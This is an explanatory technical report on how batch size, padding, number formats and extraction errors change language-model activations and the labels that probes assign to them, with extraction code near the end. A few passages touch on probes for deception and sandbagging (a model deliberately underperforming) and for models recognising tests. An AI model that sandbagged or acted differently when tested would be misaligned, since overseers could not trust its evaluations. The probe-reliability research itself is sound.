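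A fixed batch shape offers less protection in mixture-of-experts models than in other models. The number of tokens each expert receives depends on the content of the other prompts. If the software collects those tokens into one matrix per expert, that matrix can change size even when the batch does not, which can lead the software to use a different kernel. Kasa and colleagues' replacement test used classifiers without experts, so its bit-identical results may not hold for mixture-of-experts models.

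Qwen3-235B, which gave 80 different texts, is a mixture-of-experts model, and batch-invariant kernels were enough to make all its answers identical. So in that test, routing stayed the same once the arithmetic did. But every request used the same prompt, so the test doesn't show how different prompts in the same batch would affect each other's routing.

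## Do small numerical differences change what a probe says?

Rounding differences rarely change the label a probe predicts from a prompt, because few prompts have scores close enough to the threshold. They have a larger effect when the probe runs on text the model is generating. A tiny error can change which token the model picks next, and from then on the probe gets activations for a different text.

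The most direct evidence comes from Khatri, who trained probes under one batch size and number format and tested them under others.

### Training in one configuration, testing in the others

Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B at batch sizes 4, 8 and 16 in fp32, fp16 and bf16. The probes classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and text messages as spam or ordinary. Khatri used a third dataset, the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, only to compare activations.

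After reading each prompt, the model generated 20 tokens, choosing the most likely token each time. The study recorded activations at the last prompt token and at generated tokens 5, 10 and 20. For each of these tokens, it recorded activations after the third layer and at 50%, 75% and 100% of the way through the model.

Some probes were logistic regressions, the classifier described at the start, and others were small neural networks with one or three hidden layers. Khatri trained each probe on activations extracted at batch size 4 in one number format, then tested it, without retraining, on the same test texts in every available configuration. The 768 probes gave 5,568 accuracy comparisons, 1,392 of them at the last prompt token.

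Khatri planned 864 probes but dropped the fp16 runs for Gemma. Some of Gemma's activations exceed 65,504, the largest number fp16 can hold, and from the middle of the model onwards every fp16 activation was NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result. This kind of failure is far more serious than a rounding difference, but it is easy to detect by searching the stored arrays for NaN.

Llama and Qwen were too large in fp32 for the L4 GPU used for the other runs, so their fp32 runs used an A100. Comparing fp32 with a 16-bit format for these two models therefore also means comparing different GPUs. The comparisons between batch sizes don't have this problem, because both runs always used the same type of GPU.

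### How far the activations move

To compare two runs, Khatri used the relative distance between the activations for the same text, layer and token:

```
relative distance = ‖h_a − h_b‖ / ‖h_a‖
```

The table gives the median distance between the two vectors at the last prompt token when only the batch size changed. A distance of 0.01 means the difference between the vectors is 1% as long as the activation.

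| Model | fp32 | fp16 | bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0.0017 | 0.013 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0.0013 | 0.010 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0000005 | no valid result | 0.0049 |

For Llama and Qwen, the bf16 distances are almost eight times the fp16 ones. Since fp16 stores three more fraction bits than bf16, its rounding steps are 2³ = 8 times finer, so rounding alone would produce about this ratio.

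In fp32, at least 99.9% of the prompt activations from Llama and Qwen were bit-identical across batch sizes. Gemma's were not, although the differences were tiny, so fp32 is not always batch-invariant. The fp32 runs used the A100 for Llama and Qwen and the L4 for Gemma, so the contrast could come from either the model or the GPU.

In Gemma, changing the batch size within bf16 changed the activations slightly more than converting the model from fp32 to bf16 at a fixed batch size (0.0049 against 0.0044). Keeping the same number format therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller difference. The gap is small, and Gemma is the only model for which both comparisons used the same GPU.

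The noise had no consistent direction. The three distances between activations at batch sizes 4, 8 and 16 were about equal in all 224 cases with 16-bit formats. If larger batches pushed activations steadily one way, the distance from 4 to 16 would be about the sum of the other two. Each batch size thus acts like a fresh draw of rounding noise.

The rounding errors also grew little with depth. Activations in deeper layers typically differed 1.6 times as much as those after the third layer.

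### How often predictions change

At the last prompt token, changing the configuration left accuracy exactly the same in 74% of the tests. The average change was 0.04 percentage points and the largest was 0.47 points. On the 1,066 test sentences from film reviews, 0.47 points is a net change of five predictions.

Khatri also compared the predictions one by one to find the flip rate, which is the share of texts whose predicted label differs between two runs. This part of the study used only probes trained on fp32 activations from the final layer. At the last prompt token, 0.076% of labels flipped, or about one in 1,300. The rate depended on what had changed between the runs:

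| Difference between the runs | Labels flipped, last prompt token | Labels flipped, generated token 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0 | 0 |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 0.018% | 0.63% |
| Batch size, in bf16 | 0.143% | 3.63% |
| fp32 against fp16 | 0.012% | 0.72% |
| fp32 against bf16 | 0.117% | 4.37% |
| bf16 against fp16 | 0.102% | 4.05% |

At the prompt, changing the batch size flipped about eight times as many labels in bf16 as in fp16, which matches the ratio of the activation distances. This makes sense if only texts near the threshold can flip. Noise that is eight times larger can change labels in a band eight times wider around the threshold, and that band should contain roughly eight times as many texts. The close match is partly luck, because the fp16 rate represents only about six flips.

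In fp32, changing only the batch size flipped no labels in 201,960 comparisons across the four token positions. These comparisons include Gemma, whose fp32 activations differed slightly.

### Why accuracy hides flips

Accuracy counts how many predictions are correct but not which ones. When a two-class probe changes a prediction, the new one is either a gain (wrong before, right now) or a loss (right before, wrong now). For n texts:

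```
flip rate       = (gains + losses) / n
accuracy change = (gains − losses) / n
```

If 15 of 1,000 texts gain a correct label and 12 lose one, 2.7% of labels flip but accuracy rises by only 0.3 points. The results at generated token 20 were similar, with 2.76% of labels flipping and accuracy changing by 0.31 points on average. At the prompt, the flip rate was about twice the average change in accuracy.

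The flips were also balanced between the classes. At token 20, 6,671 predictions changed from the first class to the second and 6,813 changed the other way.

Balanced flips matter little when a researcher only wants to know how well a layer's activations predict a label, but they matter more when a system acts on individual messages or a researcher is studying which examples a probe gets wrong.

The same thing happens with answers that language models generate. Many chat formats insert today's date into the model's instructions. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) varied only this date for six models on four benchmarks. Changing one plausible date to another switched a median of 6.6% of test items between correct and incorrect, but changed accuracy by a median of 2.3 points. In one case, 20.5% of items switched and accuracy changed by 3.5 points.

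A new date changes the model's input, so those flips don't come from rounding. But when Zahran and colleagues kept the date fixed and reduced the batch size from 32 to 8, 4.2% of items switched. That is about 30 times Khatri's bf16 flip rate for probes on prompts. The tasks differ, but a large gap is plausible because a generated answer depends on many token choices in a row.

### How close to the threshold a prediction must be

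Kasa and colleagues prove a simple limit on which labels can change. Let m be the margin in probability, meaning the gap between the most likely class and the runner-up in the first run. Let TV be the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the class probabilities between the two runs. With two classes, TV is just the change in either probability. Then:

```
the label can change only if m ≤ 2 × TV
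```

The most likely class can lose at most TV in probability, and the runner-up can gain at most TV, so the gap between them shrinks by at most twice TV. If a probe gives "spam" 52% and "not spam" 48%, a shift of two percentage points is enough for a tie. At 90% and 10%, a tie takes a shift of 40 points. A shift large enough for a tie won't necessarily change the label, since it may widen the gap instead.

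If rounding adds a small vector δ to the activation h, a linear probe's score w · h + b changes by w · δ. The label can change only if the original score's distance from the threshold is at most |w · δ|.

Suppose the activation has length 100 and changes by 1%, so δ has length 1, and suppose w has length 0.5. The score then changes by at most 0.5, which happens only if δ is parallel to w. If δ points in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the score typically changes by about 0.008, which is 64 times less.

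Khatri found that rounding noise tends to be largest in the directions in which the activations vary most. A probe may well rely on some of these directions, so we can't assume that the noise misses them. The labels are stable mainly because most texts' scores are further from the decision threshold than the noise moves them.

The language model's most likely next token is less stable than the probe's label. The same bf16 change of batch size altered the most likely next token for 2.1% of texts but flipped only 0.14% of probe labels at the prompt. The model's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, and the top two often have nearly equal probabilities.

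### Large shifts that leave the label alone

Kasa and colleagues also measured the effect of batch size on their text classifiers. In fp32, no label changed in 226,104 comparisons, and no probability moved by as much as 0.001 percentage points. In bf16, one probability moved by 56.7 points.

The flips were still much more common at small margins. In bf16, 30.6% of labels changed where the margin was below one point, compared with 0.18% where it was 25 points or more. The 56.7-point shift occurred at a wide margin and did not change the label. This can happen only with more than two classes, because with two, a shift of more than 50 points always changes which class is ahead.

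All 375 flips observed in bf16 met the condition m ≤ 2 × TV, as the proof guarantees, and 56.5% of the predictions that met it flipped. But this test requires both runs, because TV is computed from their results. The margin from one run is a weaker guide. To catch 95% of the flips, a researcher would have to flag every prediction with a margin below 46 points. Flips are most frequent near a tie, but moderately confident predictions can also flip.

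These results may overstate the risk for a last-token probe. Some of the classifiers score a class by adding up the log-probabilities of every token in the text, so rounding errors can accumulate. When Kasa and colleagues cut 256 film reviews to different lengths and compared batch sizes 1 and 32 in bf16, the largest change in a score rose from 0.41 at 32 tokens to 1.53 at 256 tokens, and the number of flips from two to seven. A last-token probe reads a single vector, and Khatri found almost no relationship between a prompt's length and how far its activation moved.

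Labels can also flip more often when there are more classes, because the probability is divided among more alternatives and the top two tend to be closer. The same bf16 change flipped 2 of 64 labels in a two-class task and 4 or 5 of 64 in a five-class task, although the scores moved only about half as much in the five-class task. These counts are too small to give a reliable ratio.

Image classifiers provide better evidence for the role of margin. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) examines what happens when developers convert a trained model to run on devices such as phones. The researchers picked the 200 images with the smallest margins in the original model. One 8-bit conversion of ResNet-50 changed the labels of 51 of them, compared with 10 of 200 random images. Margins measured before conversion therefore indicated where labels were likely to change, even though the cause was a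 different kind of rounding.

### Thresholds and rankings

Monitors often use a threshold above 50% to avoid false alarms. The margin that matters is then the distance from that threshold. If the alarm goes off at 95%, a small numerical difference could push a prediction of 94% over the threshold.

When Kasa and colleagues switched their classifiers from fp32 to bf16, 3.1% of the decisions based on such fitted thresholds changed. The switch also replaced 12.7% of the texts ranked in the top 1%.

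Khatri's probes kept their rankings much better. The average change in AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one) was at most 0.05 points at any token position. At a threshold that gives 1% false alarms, the share of positive texts detected changed by at most 0.34 points.

The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. The texts in a top-1% list may all have very similar scores, so a tiny change in scores can replace some of them with texts from just below the cut-off. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, most of which stays the same. Someone who uses a probe to choose a few texts for human review should therefore check whether the list changes, rather than rely on AUROC.

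### When the generated text changes

Flip rates rise sharply during generation because the two runs may no longer be processing the same text. Khatri used the model's stored output scores at the recorded positions to work out which token each run had chosen. With bf16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of texts, and by token 20 the two runs were on different tokens for 25% of them. With fp16 the shares were 0.4% and 3.6%, and with fp32 the two runs always chose the same tokens.

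The next table groups the texts by whether the two runs chose the same token at every recorded position.

| Where the probe reads | All texts | Same tokens | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Where the tokens matched, the flip rate barely rose during generation. It was about twice the rate at the prompt, possibly because some of these texts had differed briefly between two recorded positions. Where the tokens differed, the rate rose to nearly 13%. The rate at token 5 is lower partly because only a third of these texts had visibly diverged by then.

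The label in these tasks describes the prompt, for instance whether the original message was spam, so it doesn't change with what the model writes afterwards. When the two predictions differ, one of them is therefore wrong. Yet the probes were about as accurate on texts that had diverged as on texts that had not. The new wording affected which texts the probes got wrong more than it affected the number of errors.

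Kasa and colleagues extend their margin condition to generation. At each step, both runs choose the same token if the top token's score leads the next highest by more than twice the largest change in any score. The whole text is guaranteed to match only if every step meets this condition. After the first different token, the two runs have different inputs, so rounding is no longer the only source of differences.

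They illustrated this with GPT-2 and three prompts, comparing batch sizes 1 and 32. In bf16 the runs diverged after 4, 9 and 14 steps, and between 91 and 119 of the 128 generated tokens differed. In fp32 they never diverged. The prompt with the smallest initial margin was the last to diverge, so you can't tell from that margin how long two generations will match.

Researchers who train probes on a fixed set of texts avoid this problem. If they run a finished text through the model in one pass, the model generates no new tokens, so Khatri's results for prompts are the relevant ones.

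### What the probe tests leave open

Khatri padded every prompt on the left to 128 tokens, so the padded width and side never changed. The study therefore provides no evidence about errors such as reading the wrong column or leaving out the mask, which would have affected every run equally.

Changing the padded width probably causes rounding noise of a similar size, because it also changes the shape of the matrix multiplications. But it affects attention too, so the flip rates may not be exactly the same. Every text ran at every batch size, so the noise could not be linked to the labels, as it could be if the two classes ran in different batches.

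The batches were small compared with those on busy servers, and the tasks were fairly easy. Average accuracy at the last prompt token was 85% to 87% for film reviews and 98% to 99% for spam. At generated tokens, accuracy changed by an average of 0.36 points on the film reviews and 0.20 points on the easier spam task, which would fit with harder tasks having smaller margins. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive for the same reason.

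Nearest-neighbour probes may be more sensitive too. Such a probe labels a text using the training texts with the most similar activations, and rounding can change which ones are closest. Khatri compared each prompt's ten nearest neighbours in two runs by dividing the number of shared neighbours by the number that appeared in either list. The overlap averaged 0.95 in bf16 and 0.99 in fp16, and the lowest value was 0.70. Replacing one neighbour gives 9/11, or 0.82, so an average of 0.95 would arise if a little over a quarter of prompts each had one neighbour replaced. Khatri didn't train a nearest-neighbour probe, and one new neighbour often won't change the majority label.

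According to Khatri, an August 2026 study of safety probes by Khatri and Dun Li Chan also found that batch size hardly affected prompt activations. The two studies share an author, so an independent replication would still be useful.

It is also unclear how these changes compare with the effect of retraining the same probe with a different random seed. Khatri used only one seed for each probe. Repeating the whole procedure with that seed reproduced every accuracy exactly, so probe training added no noise of its own, but this does not show how much a new seed would change the accuracies.

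Two studies give a rough idea of how much probe scores vary between training seeds. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) trained probes for syntax with three seeds, and the standard deviation of accuracy ranged from 0 to 6.4 points, depending on the model. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of only 48 examples, where each example changes accuracy by about two points, so part of this spread comes from the small sample. *SpanUQ* (2026) used five seeds to train probes that estimate a model's uncertainty and tested them all on the same data. The standard deviation of AUROC was between 0.5 and 1.7 points.

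These probes had different tasks and designs, and a logistic regression should depend less on its seed than a neural network does. Still, judging by these numbers, retraining a probe with a new seed could easily change its accuracy on prompts more than changing the batch size would.

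## When can a batching artifact pass for a finding?

A batching error can look like a finding when it affects one class of prompts differently from the other. The probe can then learn the error itself and score well on a property that the model may not represent. An error unrelated to the label acts as noise, which usually makes a probe worse.

### Errors unrelated to the label

Suppose a probe reads the activation along one direction, and an error adds random noise to the value there. If the noise is independent of the value and the label, it shrinks the slope of a linear fit by the attenuation factor:

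```
λ = var(signal) / (var(signal) + var(noise))
```

The signal is the error-free value along that direction, and its variance measures how much that value differs between prompts. λ is 1 when there is no noise and 0.5 when the signal and noise variances are equal.

Changing the batch size in bf16 moved activations by about 0.01 of their length in Khatri's measurements. If that noise were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, a single direction would typically get

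```
0.01 / √4096 = 0.01 / 64 ≈ 0.00016 of the activation's length
```

For an activation of length 100, this is a shift of 0.016. If the signal has a standard deviation of 1, λ is 0.9998 and the loss is negligible.

But the noise is not spread evenly. Khatri took the 50 directions in which the activations vary most and ranked them by activation variance and by noise variance. The two rankings were similar, with a median rank correlation of 0.88. If all the noise lay in those 50 directions, the noise in each would be about 0.0014 of the activation's length, nine times the first estimate.

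The signal is also larger in those directions, which limits the noise's effect. If the noise variance is proportional to the activations' own variance, λ is the same in every direction and depends only on the total variances. λ would be 0.999 if differences between prompts made up 10% of the activations' mean squared length, and 0.99 if they made up 1%. These values assume both the shares and proportionality, which a rank correlation doesn't prove. They fit the tiny accuracy changes that Khatri measured at the last prompt token.

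Larger errors can also be unrelated to the label. Suppose a fault replaces one activation in 32 with a vector that contains no information about the prompt, and a two-class probe is right 95% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy would be about 93.6%. The risk with such errors is that a researcher concludes that a layer doesn't encode something when it does.

### Two classes with different lengths

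Suppose that prompts in class A average 10 tokens, prompts in class B average 40, and the code pads every prompt to 64 tokens. A typical A prompt gets 54 pad tokens and a typical B prompt gets 24, so the amount of padding nearly determines the label. Three of the errors described earlier can make the activation depend on the amount of padding. The numbers in this table are calculated, not measured.

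| Error | What differs | Class A | Class B | Any prompt run alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index −1 with right padding | columns between the last real token and the one the code reads | 54 | 24 | 0 |
| Column positions with left padding | position id of the first real token | 54 | 24 | 0 |
| Unmasked left padding | share of the last token's attention that goes to padding, if all scores are equal | 84% | 37.5% | 0 |

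With index −1, the probe reads the pad token in column 63. In a rotary model, this token's attention to the text depends on how far back the text is, which differs between the classes. In GPT-2, the class can affect the pad token more directly, through its position embedding. If the code computes position ids from the running sum of the attention mask, the sum stops rising where the text ends, so every later pad token gets the same position id as the last real token. That id is 9 for a typical A prompt and 39 for a typical B prompt, and GPT-2 adds a different vector for each.

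In Kasa and colleagues' notation, a prompt of L tokens in a batch of width T has column positions T − L to T − 1. Here they are 54 to 63 for class A and 24 to 63 for class B. The last token has id 63 in both classes, so a last-token probe can pick up the difference only through attention to earlier tokens. A probe on the average activation can pick it up more directly, because the average id is 58.5 in class A and 43.5 in class B. In rotary models the shift cancels apart from rounding, so probes can't pick up the difference this way.

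Unmasked padding receives a larger share of attention in the shorter prompts. Assuming that pad tokens and real tokens get equal attention scores is extreme, but the gap between the classes remains even if the model mostly ignores the padding. If each pad token's score before the softmax is 5 lower than each real token's, padding gets 3.5% of the attention in class A, which has the shorter prompts, and 0.4% in class B. Himelstein and colleagues plotted Llama 2 activations with 0, 8 and 128 unmasked pad tokens. The activations for harmful and harmless prompts both shifted as the number of pad tokens rose, but the amount of padding did not depend on the label.

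Even when extraction is correct, a probe can use a prompt's length. With order positions, the last tokens of typical A and B prompts in GPT-2 have ids 9 and 39. These ids depend only on the prompt, so they stay the same when it runs alone. Padding errors, however, depend on the gap between the prompt's length and the padded width, which changes with the batch.

### Extracting each class in its own batches

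Giving the classes similar lengths doesn't solve the problem if the script extracts each class separately. This happens easily when each class has its own file and the code loops over the files.

Suppose a script batches each class separately and pads each batch to its longest prompt. Most prompts in both classes have about 20 tokens, but the longest prompt in a typical batch has 30 tokens in class A and 60 in class B. A 20-token prompt then typically gets 10 pad tokens in class A and 40 in class B. A classifier could tell these two prompts apart by padded width but not by prompt length. If the script shuffled the classes together before forming batches, padded width would carry little information about the label.

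Padding everything to one fixed width removes this link, but other features of the batch can still follow the label:

- A researcher may use smaller batches for the class with longer texts, to save memory.
- If one class comes from a template that gives every prompt the same length, its batches may need no padding. The Transformers library may then use a different attention kernel for that class.
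- With dynamic 8-bit quantization, the shared scale may come from the largest activation in the batch, and every prompt in the batch has the same label.

A prompt's row number in the batch can affect whether its results are correct. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) describes a fault in PyTorch's Apple GPU backend. When an array has more than about 4.3 billion elements, some matrix multiplications return wrong values without an error message. In a sentiment test with 2,048 texts in one batch, only the last 683 results were corrupted. The fault changed 18.9% of all predictions and lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 63.9%.

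That test did not involve a probe, but it shows how sorting texts by label could inflate a probe's accuracy. If the first 1,024 rows belonged to class A and the rest to class B, every corrupted row would be in class B. A probe that detected only corruption would classify 1,707 of the 2,048 texts correctly, or 83%. Few people run batches this large, but any fault that depends on a text's row in the batch would have the same effect on sorted data.

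### Why held-out accuracy misses the artifact

Researchers normally extract all activations once and then split them at random into training and test sets. The artifact has the same relation to the label in both sets, so a probe that learned the artifact also does well on the test set. Cross-validation has the same weakness because it repeats the same kind of split. Shuffling the labels to check for chance results doesn't help either, because the artifact is associated with the label in these data.

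A simple calculation shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose the genuine signal separates two classes by 1 standard deviation along one direction, and the artifact separates them by 3 along another. With normally distributed, independent noise:

| Probe and test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested without the artifact | 69% |
| Trained and tested with the artifact | 94% |
| Trained with the artifact, tested without it | 56% |

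The last probe does worse than one trained without the artifact, because it gives the artifact three times as much weight as the signal. The 56% figure also depends on prompts without the artifact lying halfway between the two classes, which they don't in the length example. Class B has less padding than class A, and a prompt run alone has none, so if the effect grows steadily with padding, the probe would label nearly every prompt run alone as B. In a mixed batch, the padding would vary with the other prompts, and the probe's errors would look random.

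Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, found a similar case in which high held-out accuracy was misleading, though because of the dataset rather than padding. They probed Qwen3-14B for three types of reasoning, using 250 problems of each type, with each type drawn from a different benchmark. The probe reached 100% in cross-validation, and a label-shuffling test gave a p-value below 0.0002. But a probe for the source benchmark necessarily reached 100% too, because benchmark and reasoning type were the same variable.

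When they removed everything in the activations that could be linearly predicted from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that format explains the whole separation, but the test can't show that. Because the benchmark matched the label exactly, removing it would also have removed any average difference between genuine representations of reasoning. It is safer to conclude that these data can't distinguish an effect of format from a difference in reasoning.

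Testing a probe on a different dataset can show that it relied on something specific to its training dataset, but not what that was. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, trained probes to detect unsafe requests about images. Some probes without access to the request still reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90 on new images from the same benchmarks, because many of the labels could be predicted from the images alone. When they trained probes on one benchmark and tested them on another, AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. A batching artifact could produce the same pattern, so a drop like this is not by itself evidence of a padding error.

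A random split can also make a probe look too weak. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used a dataset of paired examples that are nearly identical but have opposite labels. When the split put one member of a pair in training and the other in the test set, accuracy at one layer was 24%. Keeping pairs together raised it to 56%.

### Could rounding alone do it?

A probe could detect the label from rounding error only if rounding shifted the activations of a whole class in roughly the same way. A common shift of 0.01 would add the full 0.01 along its own direction, which is 64 times the estimate for random noise spread evenly across directions.

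A probe could in principle learn such a shift. Suppose activation vectors vary between prompts by 30% of their length, spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. The standard deviation along each direction is then 0.47% of the length. If a shift of 1% of the length were common to all prompts in one class, a probe with unlimited training data could separate two otherwise identical classes with 86% accuracy. With a common shift of 0.1%, accuracy would be 54%.

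Khatri's results are evidence against a common shift but don't exclude one. The equal distances between batch sizes 4, 8 and 16 rule out a steady drift. However, the distances would also be equal if each batch size had its own fixed shift in an unrelated direction.

Khatri also subtracted each run's average activation, which removes any shift common to all prompts, and then rotated one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible. In bf16, a relative difference of about 1.6% remained. The noise was therefore not just a common shift, although it could have included a smaller one.

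Neither result covers the case where each class has its own batches. Still, rounding alone seems unlikely to produce a strong false finding, especially in fp32. A wrong column, shifted positions in GPT-2 or unmasked padding is a more plausible cause because each can change activations much more than rounding can.

### How often labels follow length

Several studies have found that labels vary with prompt length, as in the length example. None of them reports a padding error, but they show that the conditions for a length-related artifact are common.

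*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a probe to predict, before a model had written any code, whether that code would pass its tests. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. With the linear effect of length removed from the activations, the probe still reached 0.842, so length explained only a small part of its success.

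The gap is smaller in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which predicted whether a model would answer logic problems correctly. Predictions from prompt length and the number of proof steps scored 0.686, and predictions from the activations scored 0.758. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), one probe scored 0.429 at finding where reasoning went wrong, and a rule based on length scored 0.446. The difference was within the margin of error, so the probe showed no advantage over the rule.

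A signal that seems to be about meaning can also reflect length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counted expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" in a model's answers to predict whether the answers were correct. The counts gave an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after the effect of answer length was removed.

Studies of deception face the same problem, because instructions to lie are often longer than instructions to be honest. *Rift* (2026) used 20 geography facts to compare how many dimensions the activations occupied under the two kinds of prompt, and equalised the lengths by putting repeated "Note:" tokens in front of the honest prompts. The measure still separated the two kinds perfectly, but the filler raised the honest value from 0.160 to 0.179, closing about a quarter of the gap to the lying value of 0.238. The model could attend to these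 ordinary tokens, so the result also suggests what unmasked padding might do to such a measure.

A basic precaution is to compare the probe with a classifier given only simple features of the prompt, such as its length and keywords. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses this comparison and notes that most probing studies omit it. The comparison can still miss artifacts from extracting each class in separate batches, because padded width is a property of the batch, not the prompt.

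Research on whether models recognise tests has several of these risks. According to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), standard probes for this are trained on benchmark questions against ordinary chat messages, so a probe can tell the two apart by format. In the same field, Singh and Chaudhary used fixed indices that often landed on pad or end-of-sequence tokens. If an index lands on padding more often in one format than in the other, a probe could learn that difference, though neither study measured this.

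### Results that changed after an extraction fix

There seems to be no published case in which fixing the padding alone reversed a probe's result. Balogh's false plateau in Gemma 2 comes closest, but it concerned sparse autoencoders. The documented corrections to probes and related methods involve other extraction errors.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* reports a probe on Mistral-7B that scored at chance (AUROC 0.534) when the start token was duplicated. Removing the extra token changed both the result and the layer that the selection procedure chose. The paper doesn't interpret the corrected result because it has no chance baseline for this model. The case therefore shows that one extra token can affect a conclusion, but it doesn't show that the probe works.

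*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) corrected an error that affected every prompt. The library had already normalised the final activations, and the researchers' code normalised them again. When they used these activations to reconstruct the model's most likely next token, they got the right one only 16% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction. They withdrew their division of models into two types, but the extraction error may not have been the only reason, because they had also changed the prompts and the set of examples.

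*How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) reports a false pattern caused by padding in a vision model. One group of units appeared to respond strongly to every stimulus. The group disappeared when the researchers sampled only the central parts of the model's internal image maps, because it came from padding at the edges. The network always uses this padding, so they kept the affected units in their main analysis. That reason doesn't apply to artifacts from batch padding, which isn't a fixed part of the network.

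A surprising result can also remain after a fix. *A deception probe result changed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes probes trained on role-played deception and tested on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The author replaced the sandbagging responses with a short fixed sentence that gave the same answer. This raised AUROC by 0.207 for a probe on activations averaged over the whole response, but lowered it by 0.192 for a probe on the last four tokens.

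The author later found that the code had incorrectly split some training responses, starting a new assistant message partway through. Fixing this changed the gap between the two effects only from 0.400 to 0.395. The choice of tokens to average mattered far more. The source dataset alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946, and the author doesn't know whether the probes used that information.

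## How should activations be extracted and checked?

For most models that generate text, the safest fast method is to pad on the right and use the attention mask to find each prompt's last real token. Because the padding comes after the real tokens, it can't shift their position ids, and they can't attend to it even if the mask is missing. The main remaining risk is using the wrong index, and printing the token at that index is enough to check it. Other methods suit some situations better, but more of their errors are silent.

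### Five ways to run the prompts

| Method | Speed | What has to be right | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt at a time | slowest | no padding at all | the script pads single prompts to a fixed length |
| Right padding | fast | the index | index −1 reads a pad token |
| Left padding | fast | the mask and the position ids | one of them is missing, with no warning |
| Groups of equal length | fast if many prompts share a length | the mix of classes in each group | batch shape follows the label |
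| Packing | fastest if lengths vary a lot | the boundaries between prompts, in every layer | one prompt influences the next |

Running each prompt alone is the simplest method, and it gives reference activations for checking other methods. It is slow, but researchers normally extract activations once and store them, so a small dataset may not need a more complicated method. The *SWE-Pruner Pro* researchers stored activations for 22,609 samples and could then train their classifier from the files in about 15 minutes on eight GPUs, without running the language model again.

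Right padding looks like this in simplified Python:

```
tokenizer.padding_side = "right"
batch = tokenizer(prompts, padding=True, return_tensors="pt")
mask  = batch["attention_mask"]
out   = model(**batch, output_hidden_states=True)

columns = torch.arange(mask.shape[1])
last    = (mask * columns).amax(dim=1)
rows    = torch.arange(len(prompts))
acts    = out.hidden_states[layer][rows, last]
```

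Left padding has a simpler index but needs explicit position ids:

```
tokenizer.padding_side = "left"
batch = tokenizer(prompts, padding=True, return_tensors="pt")
mask  = batch["attention_mask"]
assert mask[:, -1].all()

positions = (mask.cumsum(dim=1) - 1).clamp(min=0)
out  = model(**batch, position_ids=positions, output_hidden_states=True)
acts = out.hidden_states[layer][:, -1]
```

The `assert` line stops the program if the last column contains padding, which can happen if other code has switched the tokenizer back to right padding. In both versions, `hidden_states[0]` holds the embeddings, so the first layer's output is `hidden_states[1]`. If the prompts are already in a chat format, the tokenizer call also needs `add_special_tokens=False` to avoid adding a second start token.

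Left padding is worth the extra care when the extraction script also generates text or a probe uses the last few tokens of every prompt.

Padding to a long fixed width wastes a lot of computation. The three statements contain 16 real tokens. They fill 24 token positions when padded to the longest statement, and 384 when padded to 128 tokens each. In a trial by Kasa and colleagues, padding each batch only to its longest text cut the number of processed tokens by 73.5%.

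Grouping prompts of the same length removes padding. But rare lengths end up in small batches, so batch shape depends on prompt length, and therefore on the label if the two classes differ in length. Sorting prompts by length and adding a little padding has the same drawback. Mixing the classes within each group helps, except at lengths that occur in only one class.

### Packing prompts without padding

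Packing joins the prompts end to end in a single row. The three statements would fill 16 columns, with their full stops in columns 2, 7 and 15, and position ids would restart from zero at each prompt. The model then has to block attention between prompts, so that "Paris" can't attend to "Ice floats."

Hugging Face's *Padding-free training* recommends computing the boundaries between packed prompts in advance with `DataCollatorWithFlattening`. In the older method, the attention code computes them from the position ids, which return to zero at the start of each prompt. For ordinary attention layers, packing relies on FlashAttention kernels. The guide also warns against passing an attention mask, because it conflicts with the packed layout.

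Restarting the position ids is not enough to separate sequences in linear-attention layers, such as the recurrent layers in Qwen3.5, or in causal convolutions. A linear-attention layer keeps only a running state, and the formula that updates it doesn't use the position id, so the state carries over when the numbering restarts.

With the values from the earlier recurrent-layer example (a decay of 0.9 and an input of 1 per token), the state would be 5.7 after the first two statements. The state at "The" in prompt C would build on that value instead of on zero, and about 2.5 of it would remain at C's full stop.

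The researcher has to pass an extra array, `seq_idx`, to reset the state. It gives the number of the prompt that each token belongs to. Without it, the layer treats the whole row as one text. There is no warning because, according to Hugging Face, a check at that point would interfere with compiling the model. The layer also treats the row as one text if the specialised kernels aren't installed, since the fallback code ignores the boundaries.

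This error could be worse than visible padding, because another prompt's text leaks in. If neighbouring prompts in a row share a label, a probe might read the label from the neighbour. To test for a leak, researchers can replace the first prompt in a row with a different one of the same length and rerun the model in fp32. The later prompts' activations should not change.

### Padding defaults in common tools

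Tokenizers in the Transformers library usually pad on the right by default, but some, such as Gemma 2's, do not. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a tokenizer takes its padding side from a class attribute unless the user sets one.

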